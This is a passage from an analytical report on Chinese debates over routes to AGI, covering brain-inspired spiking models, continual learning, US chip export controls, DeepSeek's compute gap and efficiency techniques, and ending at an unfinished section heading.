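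Pan and colleagues compare the running summary to human memory, and the selective attention in version 2.0 to the way the hippocampus and neocortex suppress noise. But engineers can reach similar designs without studying the brain. Version 2.0's attention method, MoBA, came from Moonshot, whose Kimi Linear also keeps a running summary. The summary also loses details, which probably helps explain the low score for finding facts in long texts.

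### The energy argument

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single Nvidia H100 chip can draw 700. Li takes this as a reason to copy the brain's neurons, circuits and memory. *类脑计算* (2026), a set of slides from a speaker linked to a brain-inspired chip company, puts an A100 at 1.5 trillion operations per second per watt and the brain at about 10,000 trillion. The brain figure is very rough because nobody knows how many computer operations the brain's activity equals.

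Energy used for learning is easier to compare. A brain running at 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. At 700 watts per chip, that is nearly 2,000 megawatt-hours, more than 500 times as much as the brain. But every person has to learn separately, while a company can train a model once and copy it for millions of users. The brain also starts with a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to develop.

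SpikingBrain has not yet shown that spikes deliver large savings in practice. Pan and colleagues estimate that their method uses 43 times less energy per calculation than 16-bit arithmetic. Compared with the 8-bit arithmetic that many ordinary models can also use, the saving is less than sevenfold. Both estimates assume ideal neuromorphic hardware and cover only the arithmetic. According to the slides, moving data around a chip takes more than a hundred times as much time and power as calculating with it. With spikes, a chip could avoid moving some of the data, because 18.4% of the channels in the 7-billion-parameter model never fire for a given input. If the slides are right, the total saving would be only about a fifth, however little energy the arithmetic used. Chips that store data where they process it could save much more, but ordinary networks could use those too.

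For version 2.0, the team simulated a chip designed for spikes and found that it used 46% to 48% less power than an equivalent 8-bit design. That saving would be very useful in a phone or a robot, but chips would still use far more power than the brain. It also would not by itself make a model more intelligent.

### Whether brain-inspired systems can catch up

No brain-inspired system has matched the best language models on general tasks. SpikingBrain 2.0 does not consistently match even Qwen3-4B, a tiny model by the standards of 2026. Efforts to reproduce a whole nervous system are at a much earlier stage. Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026) describes BAAI's digital nematode, which learns by reinforcement to move through fluid towards food. The real worm has 302 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a person. OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026, achieved without imitating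 the brain in any detail, count as much against the strong claim that AGI must copy the brain as against the claim that understanding requires a body.

Li replies that the work has only just begun. He says version 1.0 established only a preliminary link between its attention method and the way dendrites, the branches of a neuron, process signals. He wants later versions to have richer neurons, not just more of them. So far the team has instead simplified its neurons, because detailed ones are hard to train. Version 2.0 keeps the simplified neurons, and the team writes that conventional spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale training. Li also argued in 2025 that scaling had reached a bottleneck, which looks much less likely after the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026.

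Pan and colleagues blame the low scores in competition mathematics mainly on a lack of hard training problems. When they gave version 2.0 about 18,000 more training samples, with a stronger Qwen model as its teacher, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 33 to 47. So at least part of the gap comes from training rather than the design.

Other supporters think brain-inspired AI will matter most where language models are still weak. In *Recent advances and future prospects*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) say brain-inspired AI aims for energy efficiency, generalisation and continual learning. In *DeepSeek or ChatGPT*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) ask whether it could achieve "leapfrog development" together with large models. Huang Tiejun, who counts brain emulation as one of three routes to AGI, said in June 2026 that AI would eventually need neural structures more powerful and efficient than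 the transformer.

In *Mu-ming Poo*, a 2025 interview in Liberation Daily, Pu praises DeepSeek and predicts that language models and brain-inspired AI will converge within five years as the humanoid robot industry takes off. SpikingBrain is an early example, but it inherits most of its knowledge from Qwen, so we can't tell from it how much the brain-inspired parts contribute to intelligence. A fairer test would be to train a spiking network and an ordinary one from scratch, with the same text and amount of computation, and compare what they can do.

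## The view that language models are one part of AGI

Many Chinese researchers expect scaling to keep improving language models but think AGI will need something more. Liang Wenfeng's position is close to this, since his staircase depends on continual learning, which nobody has yet solved. Those who hold this view disagree about what developers must add and whether it will take new methods or just better engineering.

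### What Tang Jie thinks models lack

Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, set out a detailed version of this view in his keynote at the AGI-Next summit, which Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted on 10 January 2026. In ChinaTalk's translation, he compares the development of large models to the education of a child, who first memorises what is in books, then learns to reason, do mathematics and think abstractly. Tang said models still lack the human capacities for multimodal perception, memory with continual learning, and self-awareness.

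He uses "multimodal perception" to mean combining sight, sound and touch into one impression, as the brain does. He thinks this would help a model finish long tasks on a phone or computer, and so do a whole job.

Chinese laboratories have moved quickly to build models that handle more than text. According to the technology outlet AI Frontline, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in late January, was designed for several media from the start. Alibaba followed in March with Qwen3.5-Omni, which was trained on more than 100 million hours of audio and video. But it is not clear that learning to process images and sound improves a model's reasoning. Lin Junyang of Alibaba told the summit that adding vision had often made models "dumber", and he was pleased that Qwen's latest vision model roughly matched its 235-billion-parameter language model. He also said that models can see very fine details but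 have trouble telling left from right.

Tang distinguishes a person's short-term, working and long-term memory, and adds a fourth level, humanity's written record. Language models already hold much of that record in their weights, and the text they are currently reading serves as working memory. They mostly lack a lasting memory of their own experience.

Tang thinks self-awareness begins with a model explaining why it produced something and what it was trying to do. He thinks AI may one day be conscious, though he acknowledges that experts disagree. A system could presumably do most intellectual work without being conscious, but it would need to notice when its own work was wrong.

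Tang still plans to scale, but he also wants to look for new methods, largely because of cost. In the panel discussion he said that training data had perhaps grown from 10 to 30 terabytes and might reach 100, but that a company could spend one or two billion on this and get very little back. The scaling formula shows why. With an exponent of 0.3, a data term of 0.2 at 10 terabytes would fall to about 0.14 at 30 terabytes and 0.10 at 100. The second increase takes 3.5 times as much additional data as the first and lowers the loss by less. Tang wants laboratories to track "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence per unit of investment, but he did not propose a way to measure it.

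The panel's moderator, Li Guangmi, said many people thought pretraining had delivered 70% or 80% of its possible gains. That estimate was probably too pessimistic, at least for a company with OpenAI's computing power, because OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster soon afterwards. Tang's point about rising costs can still be right, because better methods lower the cost of a given gain without changing the shape of the cost curve.

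### What Huang Tiejun and Zhang Yaqin would add

In June 2023 Huang Tiejun of BAAI named three routes to AGI: "information models" trained on big data with a lot of computing power, embodied models trained by reinforcement learning, and brain emulation. Hannas and colleagues report that he thought AGI depended on integrating the three. He called what language models do "static emergence based on big data", whereas an embodied system gains new abilities by interacting with its environment. In July 2024 he said that scaling would continue to work, but that AI would also have to process information from several senses in real time.

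By early 2026 Huang was emphasizing a single method much more. In an interview that Geopolitechs translated, he says that training transformers to predict the next token leads to AGI. He wants to apply the method to any data that developers can turn into tokens, including images, robot movements and measurements of molecules. He thinks that only language data has reached its limit, and that scaling can continue as long as there is more of the world to measure. He also thinks that AGI already exists to some extent if it means doing a wide variety of tasks, but not if it requires self-awareness. Huang would therefore add mainly data to language models, while Tang also wanted new architectures.

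Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University wants new algorithms. In June 2024 he named three problems with language models: they use computing power inefficiently, they don't truly understand the physical world, and they have "boundary issues" (边界问题). Hannas and colleagues take the last to mean tokenization, because written Chinese has no spaces and software must decide where to divide it. Zhang may instead have meant that a model doesn't know the limits of its own knowledge. That would better explain why he wants to combine language models with knowledge graphs and the laws of physics, neither of which would help divide a sentence.

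The same month, in *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"), Zhang predicted that large models would be the mainstream technology for ten years, but that something new might displace the transformer within five years. He called for algorithms a hundred times more efficient, and for systems that combine probabilistic and deterministic parts. For example, a language model could propose a bridge design, and an ordinary physics program could calculate whether the bridge would stand. Agents can already do this by calling the program as a tool, so at least some of what Zhang wants doesn't have to be inside the network.

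### Why continual learning is hard

Developers normally fix a model's weights when they finish training it, so every user gets the same weights and conversations don't change them. Anything the model learns during a conversation stays only in its context, the text it can take in at one time, and is lost when the context is cleared.

A longer context postpones the problem. Lin said that Qwen's models could take in more than a million tokens, and internal versions several million, but that a longer context often makes models less intelligent, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026). Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology told the same panel that in some of his early experiments, too much memory had added noise and interfered with reasoning. He suggested that models might need something like sleep, which helps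 the brain clear out noise.

The alternative is to keep updating the weights. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what the network already knew. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, counts this among the major flaws of large models. A network with only two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose it predicts how many days a customer has to pay an invoice:

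days = a + b × h

Here h is 1 for domestic customers and 0 for foreign ones. At first a is 30 and b is 0, so every customer gets 30 days. The company then gives foreign customers 60 days, and developers train the network only on foreign invoices. Since h is 0 in all of them, b has no effect on the error and stays at 0, while a rises to 60. The network is now right about foreign customers, but it also gives domestic customers 60 days, although they should still get 30.

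Setting a to 60 and b to −30 would give the right answer for both groups. The network would find those values if the developers mixed old invoices with the new ones. This remedy, called replay, also works for large models, but developers have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. It is also hard to know which old examples to include in an update, because a large model uses the same weights for a huge number of abilities.

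A model that trains on a record of its own work will become more likely to repeat any mistake in it that nobody noticed. Continual learning therefore depends partly on the model's ability to judge its own work, which Tang also lists as missing.

### An assistant in its second month

An agent in charge of a company's customer accounts might read 60,000 words of emails, documents and meeting transcripts every working day, or about 80,000 tokens. It would fill a million-token context in two and a half weeks. The company would then have to delete some of the text, have the model summarise it, or store it all and let the model search it. Searching stored text and adding the relevant passages to the context is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

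On the third day, the manager mentions that a certain hospital always disputes its first invoice, so someone should phone before sending it. In the sixth week the agent has to invoice that hospital. If it searches its records for the hospital's name, it will probably find the remark and make the call. Retrieval works well for facts like this.

Search works less well for habits. In the first month, the manager corrected 40 of the agent's messages, usually because she wants bad news at once and routine news in a weekly summary, though she has never stated this as a rule. When the agent learns in the sixth week that a delivery will be late, a search for "late delivery" won't bring up the 40 corrections, and few of them would explain much on their own. A human assistant would have learned the manager's preference by then without trying to.

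The agent could review the corrections each evening and write down the rule they suggest. Today's models can do this to some extent, but an agent that writes down the wrong rule will follow it until someone notices. The company could instead train the model on the corrections each night, which would put the habit into the weights. But then the company would need its own copy of the model and would risk the kind of forgetting in the invoice example.

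Yao Shunyu of Tencent thinks the main obstacle to self-learning is a lack of imagination, because people haven't decided what task would prove that a system had achieved it. One possible test would be to give an agent new cases in its eighth week of work and compare it with a fresh copy of the original model that has access to the same notes. If the experienced agent did much better, it would have learned something that was not in the notes.

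### What Chinese laboratories have tried

Most of the methods the Chinese speakers described in 2026 work around a model's fixed weights without changing them. Alibaba and Moonshot have lengthened their models' context windows. Developers have also added memory features to their assistants, but these disappointed Lin. He said they only recall past events, and that using someone's name every time doesn't make a model seem clever. He thought memory that felt like a real person's was at least a year away.

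Yao said Tencent plans, in part, to give its models more background information. If a user asks what to eat today, a better model may not give a much better answer, but one given details about the weather, the neighbourhood and what the user's spouse likes can. Users could provide such details by forwarding their WeChat messages to Tencent's assistant, Yuanbao. Yao also wants to train models on records of how Tencent's engineers work. That would change the weights, but only when the company next trains a model.

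Yao argued that self-learning has already begun in a limited form. His example was Cursor, an American coding tool whose developers retrain its model every few hours on new data from users. About four months later, Tang made a similar argument in a post that AI Frontline reproduced. He wrote that true continual learning remains difficult, but that leading foreign laboratories now update their models every month. He thinks that if they reach weekly updates by 2027, that will in effect be continual learning.

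Weekly updates would keep a model up to date on news and software, but they would do little to help the assistant in its second month, because a general update gives every customer the same model and can't include one company's private correspondence. Zhipu could train a separate copy for each customer, since it already installs models on customers' own systems. But somebody would have to pay for the training, and in January Tang had complained that retraining a model each time was inefficient.

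Xu Bo of the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-wrote a 2023 paper on a brain-inspired algorithm that reduces catastrophic forgetting with little computation.

### How widespread the doubt is

The best-known evidence that Chinese scientists doubt language models can reach AGI by themselves is a January 2025 study by Hannas and colleagues for CSET. They found "a high degree of skepticism" among leading scientists. They quote ten scientists by name and also examine research papers.

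CSET searched its own collection for papers from 2021 onwards, by mainly Chinese authors, that mentioned both AGI and language models. This produced 35, and web searches added 43. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. A subject expert then reviewed the remaining 63 and chose 24 as examples of research on problems that keep language models from becoming general.

The 24 papers, 38% of the 63, do not necessarily all doubt language models. The expert picked them as examples, and many try to fix a problem, which people who believe in a technology also do. One surveys research on hallucination, and another covers cheaper ways of fine-tuning. A third, from 2021, is about controlling the text a model generates, and its authors include Tang and Yang Zhilin, who now runs Moonshot. Zhu Songchun's institute appears on ten of the 24.

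The quotations have similar problems. Hannas and colleagues looked at senior scientists at top research institutes, so their sample includes only one founder of a language-model company, Tang, and leaves out others such as Liang. Several of the scientists build large models, including Tang, whose company sells them, and Huang, whose academy develops them. They know the technology well, so their doubts about whether language models are enough deserve attention, but they clearly think the models are worth building.

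The ten scientists also make different claims. Zhu says expanding existing models cannot produce AGI. Shen Xiangyang, a former Microsoft executive, supports the view that ChatGPT's technical approach will never lead to real intelligence. Li Wu, a neuroscientist at Beijing Normal University, says that current neural networks are relatively specialised and don't work the way the brain does, and that developers won't achieve true intelligence just by adding parameters. Li's claim leaves open whether a network that is both larger and better designed could succeed.

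Most importantly, the sources that the study cites for the quotations date from October 2022 to July 2024, before OpenAI and DeepSeek released their reasoning models and before agents became useful for long tasks. Zeng Yi's statement that AI must mirror the brain is from October 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

The study is good evidence that, by mid-2024, several of China's most senior AI scientists doubted that scaling would be enough, but it doesn't show what share of Chinese researchers agreed with them. Asking a random sample of researchers, including engineers at companies, the same precise question would measure that better. The later evidence in this debate is no more representative. The January summit, for instance, featured people invited by Zhipu and Tsinghua.

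Some later statements also sound more sceptical than they are. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports that speakers at the summit thought chat-based products were reaching their limits. But they wanted to replace chatbots with agents, which also run on language models. Huanqiu reports that BAAI's list of trends for 2026 calls world models the "consensus" direction for AGI. But BAAI builds world models itself, and Liang's roadmap shows there is no such consensus.

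### Who has changed their mind since 2024

Tang's view has changed the most clearly, shifting towards language models. In 2024 he said that scaling did not guarantee AGI and that research on the brain might inspire a better approach. In January 2026 he predicted that a new paradigm would emerge within the year. In his later post he wrote that he used to think memory, continual learning and self-judging would require major paradigm shifts and years of research, but now saw them emerging through ingenious engineering "tricks". For memory, he gave the examples of long contexts and retrieval. He still considered self-judging the most elusive, though he saw early signs of it in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

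Tang's new view deserves some weight because he builds these systems and had publicly held a different opinion. But he also had a financial reason to be optimistic, since Zhipu's shares were trading at about nine times their issue price. His examples are better evidence that engineering can make up for a missing ability than that the models have acquired that ability.

It is harder to tell when Huang changed his mind. He says he used to believe that people must understand the principles of intelligence before they can build it, but that he "liberated" himself from that idea. He now compares AI to the aeroplane, which flew before anyone had a full theory of flight. In 2024, BAAI finished the first version of Emu3, which applies next-token prediction to images and video, so he may already have changed his mind by then. He still expects AI to eventually need better neural structures than the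 transformer.

Zhang's position has changed less. In his late 2025 editorial *抓住人工智能大机遇* ("Seizing the great opportunity of AI"), he writes that the gains from pretraining are flattening and that scaling is moving to reasoning and agents. As in 2024, he wants Chinese companies to explore alternatives to the transformer.

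## Whether scarce computing power closes the scaling route

Even someone who expects scaling to lead to AGI may doubt that Chinese laboratories can get enough computing power for it, because the United States restricts the chips they can buy. Some people in China respond to the shortage by trying to get more chips, and some by getting more out of each chip. Liang Wenfeng wants both more chips and more efficient models. Others see the shortage as a reason to leave the scaling route for methods that need less computation.

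### How the US controls work

The US has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules limit chip performance, so Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, such as the H20. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes how the Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. It then approved the stronger H200, but by early 2026 Beijing had not officially cleared imports, according to John Liu's CNN analysis, *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. China's leaders want good chips now, but they also want customers for Chinese chipmakers. Those chipmakers can't produce enough because Washington also restricts exports of the machines that make advanced chips.

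Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent time in other countries on chips that the controls stopped them from buying, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that advanced chips would need a licence to go to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) dates the formal rule to 19 November and says the rule treats remote access to powerful chips as an export. Providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access.

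Nvidia has also stopped selling AI chips to China, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle on 18 November (*Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Twelve days later, Nvidia said that companies renting out its advanced chips would have to verify their users' identities and locations (Stepansky, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026).

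The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China despite export controls, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including networking and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. China's total supply of advanced chips may therefore be much larger than any one laboratory's stock suggests.

### The gap that Liang and Lin describe

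Phoenix Technology's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a collection of quotations from the leaked transcript, gives most of Liang's figures. In May 2026 DeepSeek had a mixed stock of chips equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. Most of this stock had arrived in the previous month or two. Liang put the largest foreign models at about 800 billion active parameters and the largest Chinese ones at tens of billions. He said training a model as large as the foreign ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not counting chips for research. National Business Daily quotes him as saying that DeepSeek could not afford this even if it spent 50 billion yuan, the size of its fundraising round.

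American companies don't publish the size of their best models, so the 800 billion figure is Liang's estimate. The transcript is also weak evidence for exact numbers, though these are consistent with each other, since Liang counted four Huawei chips as equal to one Nvidia chip.

Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave a similar account at the AGI-Next summit in January. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says that American computing power may be 10 to 100 times China's. The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin's answer is 20% in ChinaTalk's translation, but John Liu quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent". In both versions, he adds that 20% is already very optimistic.

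Lin's estimate is about who will lead, so it is weak evidence about whether scaling works. He also blamed a shortage of people willing to take risks. Asked the same question, Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought the probability was quite high, though he named chipmaking machines and software as obstacles.

### What a larger model would cost

A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a language model is:

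C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 40 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, using 20,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100.

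| Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Relative cost | Time on 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 30 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 10 days |
| 800 billion | 30 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 20 | 7 months |
| 800 billion | 600 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁷ | 400 | 11 years |

Training the larger model on the same data would take 20 times as much computing power. If the data also grew 20-fold, to 600 trillion tokens, training would take 400 times as much. The actual figure would probably be somewhere in between, because a laboratory would want more data for a larger model but would struggle to find that much good text.

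DeepSeek could in principle finish the seven-month run, but it would have no chips left for experiments or customers, and a design mistake could waste the whole run. Liang told investors that one could force through a model of this size but could not do enough research beforehand. Serving the larger model would also take about 20 times as much computation per token as serving the smaller one.

Li Guangmi, who moderated the January panel, said that computing power at each leading model company grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company with one-twentieth of the leader's computing power has what the leader had about 16 months earlier. That delay is close to Liang's estimate. He said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the US, then 6 to 12 months, and finally summed it up as two years behind with one-twentieth of the computing power. The delay stays constant only if Chinese computing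 power grows as fast as American computing power, which the new rental rule makes harder.

### Whether China is too far from the wall to meet it

The scaling law supports Liang's claim that Chinese companies have never got near the limit Silicon Valley talks about, at least for model size. With the made-up constants from the earlier illustration, increasing a model from 40 to 800 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.08. Another 20-fold increase would lower it by only 0.03. The next increase in size is therefore worth more to a Chinese laboratory than to an American one. It is also less risky, because American companies have already shown that larger models work.

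His argument is weaker when applied to data. Laboratories everywhere draw on much the same public text, and Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. If a shortage of good text is what limits scaling, having fewer chips doesn't put China further from that limit.

Liang also attributed all the differences between the two countries, including those in talent and applications, to computing power. He contradicted this elsewhere in the meeting, when he told an investor that the bottleneck in high-quality labelled data was time rather than money or chips. He said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data.

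Continual learning, which Liang considers the most important step, may depend even less on chips. When an investor asked how to divide resources between unsolved problems like this and more predictable goals, Liang said such research needs ideas and very few chips, and compared it to a lucky draw (摸奖) that anyone can enter. By his account, a shortage of chips limits the size of DeepSeek's models but should not stop the company from finding a method for continual learning.

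### Getting more chips

Liang would be happiest if DeepSeek spent its new money on chips within six months. He doubted it could, because too few were for sale at reasonable prices.

Huawei is the main domestic alternative to Nvidia. Liang said it had offered DeepSeek about 16,000 Huawei 950 chips, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's, or 8% of what he would need for the largest model. He thought Huawei's chips could do the same work as Nvidia's but arrived two years later. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, write that several practitioners at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July were less impressed, putting Huawei's chips about two generations behind the best foreign ones. One called them "less than H100".

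Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips that can work as one large computer. By Liang's conversion, one such system is equivalent to about 2,000 Nvidia chips, so training the largest model would take 24 of them. Graylin thinks the approach is expensive but workable for training, and much less effective at lowering the cost of each token a model produces for users. Huawei did not plan to deliver the full system until the last quarter of 2026.

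Software has been another obstacle, since developers have spent years writing AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's platform. DeepSeek is rewriting its code in TileLang, a programming language that Phoenix Technology credits to a team at Peking University. Liang said this reduces speed by only 1% or 2% and makes it much easier to move to Huawei's chips. He expected the software problem to be solved within a year, leaving production as the only serious obstacle.

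He thought production would probably remain a bottleneck through 2028, but not in five years. Graylin's Chinese contacts thought China was about five years from having its own usable EUV machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Huawei hopes to get around the problem by stacking layers of circuits and shortening the time signals take to travel between them. Caixin's *Tech Brief (May 26)* (2026) reports that Huawei expects this approach to match the performance of leading 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031.

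Chinese laboratories have trained their best models mostly on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they use through partners abroad. Many models also run on Chinese chips, but running a finished model is much easier than training one. Zhipu has, however, trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's chips. In July, Triolo expected Moonshot to keep its main training on Nvidia chips unless supply or regulatory risks became unacceptable. The November rule has raised both risks. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis now thinks Chinese laboratories may move training back to China and use overseas chips to run their models.

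### Getting more from each chip

The most important way to save computation is a mixture of experts. Developers replace a large block of the network with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. By the 6ND rule, training it takes about one thirty-first of the computation that a trillion-parameter model without experts would need. The real saving is smaller because Kimi K2 is less capable than that model would be. DeepSeek reported that V2, which uses experts, cost 42.5% less to train than its earlier 67-billion-parameter model and performed better. The chips still have to store all the experts and pass tokens between them, which is one reason fast links between chips matter so much to Huawei.

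Chinese labs have also worked on making attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones, more efficient. A model normally stores information about every earlier token, which takes up a lot of memory when the text is long. DeepSeek's V2 compressed this information by 93.3%. Moonshot's Kimi Linear gets its six- to tenfold speed-up by keeping only a running summary in most layers. These gains matter most for agents that work through very long texts and would be much smaller for short questions.

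Moonshot's twofold gain in learning per token came from its optimiser, Muon. Common optimisers scale the adjustment to each parameter separately, whereas Muon treats a layer's parameters as a single table and evens out the adjustment so that a few strong patterns don't dominate it. Muon made training unstable at the scale of K2 because some attention scores grew too large. Moonshot fixed this with QK-Clip, which shrinks the parameters responsible whenever the scores pass a limit.

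Laboratories can also use less precise numbers. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, which suitable chips can process about twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones. In its tests, the change raised the loss by less than 0.25%.

Better software can save more computing power after a model's release. SemiAnalysis (2026), which tests how fast chips run models, reported a hundredfold improvement in 26 days for the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4. Poor software on the first day probably explains the size of that gain as much as the later improvements do.

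Efficiency gains alone would close the gap slowly. At the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would need almost three years to make up a factor of 20, and nearly six for a factor of 400. American laboratories would also improve in the meantime, and they can copy the methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish.

Chinese laboratories must improve faster to gain ground, and Lin thinks scarcity may help, because rich companies waste chips and have little reason to design algorithms and hardware together. He recalled that in 2021 Alibaba's chip team, which needed three years to produce a chip, asked him whether models would still be transformers by then. He answered that he didn't know whether he would still be at Alibaba. In January he was still there and models were still transformers, and he regretted not having pushed the chip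 team harder.

### Kimi K3 as a test

Chinese laboratories have kept making their models bigger despite the shortage of computing power, which suggests that it has not closed the scaling route. Chang (2026) reports in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that Alibaba passed a trillion parameters in September 2025 and DeepSeek followed with V4 in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 2.8 trillion in July.

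Moonshot's explanation for K3 supports Liang's view of scaling. According to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), the K3 team wrote in a technical report that quick gains from letting models think for longer had hidden how little it was scaling pretraining, and that this was an important reason for the widening gap with the best models. The team therefore returned to pretraining, and K3 came close to the leading models on several important tests.

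K3 is less useful for judging whether China can scale with its own chips. Triolo reports an allegation that Moonshot used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, the kind of arrangement the new rule targets. K3 may also be further from the American models than its total size suggests. If it activates about 3% of its parameters, as K2 does, it has some 90 billion active parameters. That would be nearly three times K2's 32 billion but only a ninth of Liang's figure for the largest foreign models.

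Some American critics attribute Chinese progress to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Huxiu notes that Anthropic had earlier singled out Kimi over the source of its abilities, and that people in the industry disagree about how much of this progress distillation explains. To the extent that distillation does explain it, Chinese models benefit from American computing power that is not counted in their own training costs.

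Other laboratories have used their computing power differently. Zhipu, for example, kept the same base model for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and improved it with more reinforcement learning. This suits Zhipu's customers, many of whom have to run the model on their own machines.

American models still lead the rankings. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Liang had predicted in May that Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones within the year, though he added that this would not be AGI. Chinese models have not replaced the American ones at the very top. Chinese companies lead among models with published weights, but American companies mostly keep their best models closed, so Tang Jie warned in January that success in open models might make the gap look smaller than it was.

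Money may limit further scaling as much as export controls do. Huxiu estimates that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot together earn slightly more than $2 billion a year from AI, compared with over $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if Washington lifted every restriction, the three companies could not buy chips on the scale of their American rivals without much more revenue or investment.

### Whether the shortage causes the doubts

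Zhu Songchun's position implies that chips are not the main bottleneck. If language models lack the right cognitive architecture, a laboratory with 20 times as many chips would only get further along a route that doesn't lead to general intelligence. Zhu could accept Liang's figures for what a larger model would cost, but the two men disagree about what it would be able to do. K3's progress is some evidence for Liang.

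Zhu's doubts predate the chip shortage, as does Pu Muming and Xu Bo's case for brain-inspired AI. Such doubts can also arise without a shortage, as when Yann LeCun developed his criticism of language models at Meta, which had plenty of chips.

A shortage of chips doesn't reliably make people doubt scaling. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng complains about chips more than almost anyone and still believes in scaling, and Moonshot's difficulties led it to scale pretraining more. Both companies have an interest in this view because they raise money to buy chips. Researchers at state institutes have the opposite interest, because the shortage strengthens their case for funding other approaches.

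The shortage does seem to encourage a milder doubt, about whether scaling is worth the cost. Tang's proposal to measure intelligence gained per unit of investment makes most sense for a company that can't simply buy more chips. The shortage may also make officials more willing to pay for alternatives, even if scientists first proposed them for other reasons.

Those alternatives also need chips. Graylin thinks China has a lasting advantage in robot hardware, but that its robots are held back by their software and training, the part of robotics most exposed to restrictions on computing power.

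## The argument that China can overtake by another route

A shortage of chips is a reason to look for methods that need fewer of them, but some Chinese scientists and commentators make a more ambitious case for moving away from scaling. They think another route could take China past the United States instead of leaving it slightly behind. People in China often describe this idea with one of two phrases borrowed from driving.

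### The bend and the lane

弯道超车 means overtaking on a bend, and Chinese politicians used the phrase long before the AI boom. In *科学发展，湖南弯道超车的最大技巧*, a June 2009 newspaper feature from Hunan province, the bend was the global financial crisis, which had slowed richer economies as a bend slows racing cars. Hunan's party secretary, Zhang Chunxian, said that the most skilful drivers are good at overtaking on bends. Hunan would rely on a latecomer's usual advantages, such as cheap labour, imported technology and the chance to avoid others' mistakes. When people use the phrase about technology, the bend is usually a change in the technology itself.

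换道超车 means "overtaking by changing lanes". *Chinese innovation overtakes by changing lanes*, an article from the Beijing business school CKGSB that first appeared in China Daily in August 2026, contrasts this with catching up on the same track. A company that changes lanes builds a new technological path, with its own products and industry. The article's examples include payment by QR code, camera drones, electric cars and AI models with published weights. The AI example only partly fits, because DeepSeek and Moonshot changed how companies distribute models, but their models work much like American ones.

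If China follows the same route as the leader, it can overtake only if the leader slows down. To overtake by another route, China would need that route to lead to artificial general intelligence and the leader not to take it too.

### What the argument assumes

In the case of AGI, advocates argue that the US has committed itself to language models, which will either stall or keep improving without becoming general. They say China is at least as well placed as anyone on some other route, so it should invest there first. This works only if the US doesn't follow, a condition advocates seldom discuss.

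The conclusion could be unlikely even if each of these assumptions is plausible. Suppose each of the four (American commitment, the failure of language models, China's good position and America's failure to follow) has a 60% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all four are true is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. That would justify a large country spending some money on other routes, but not putting them first.

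In practice, China seems to be investing in several paths to AGI at once, including the large models that Western companies favour, according to a commentary from CSET.

### Who makes it

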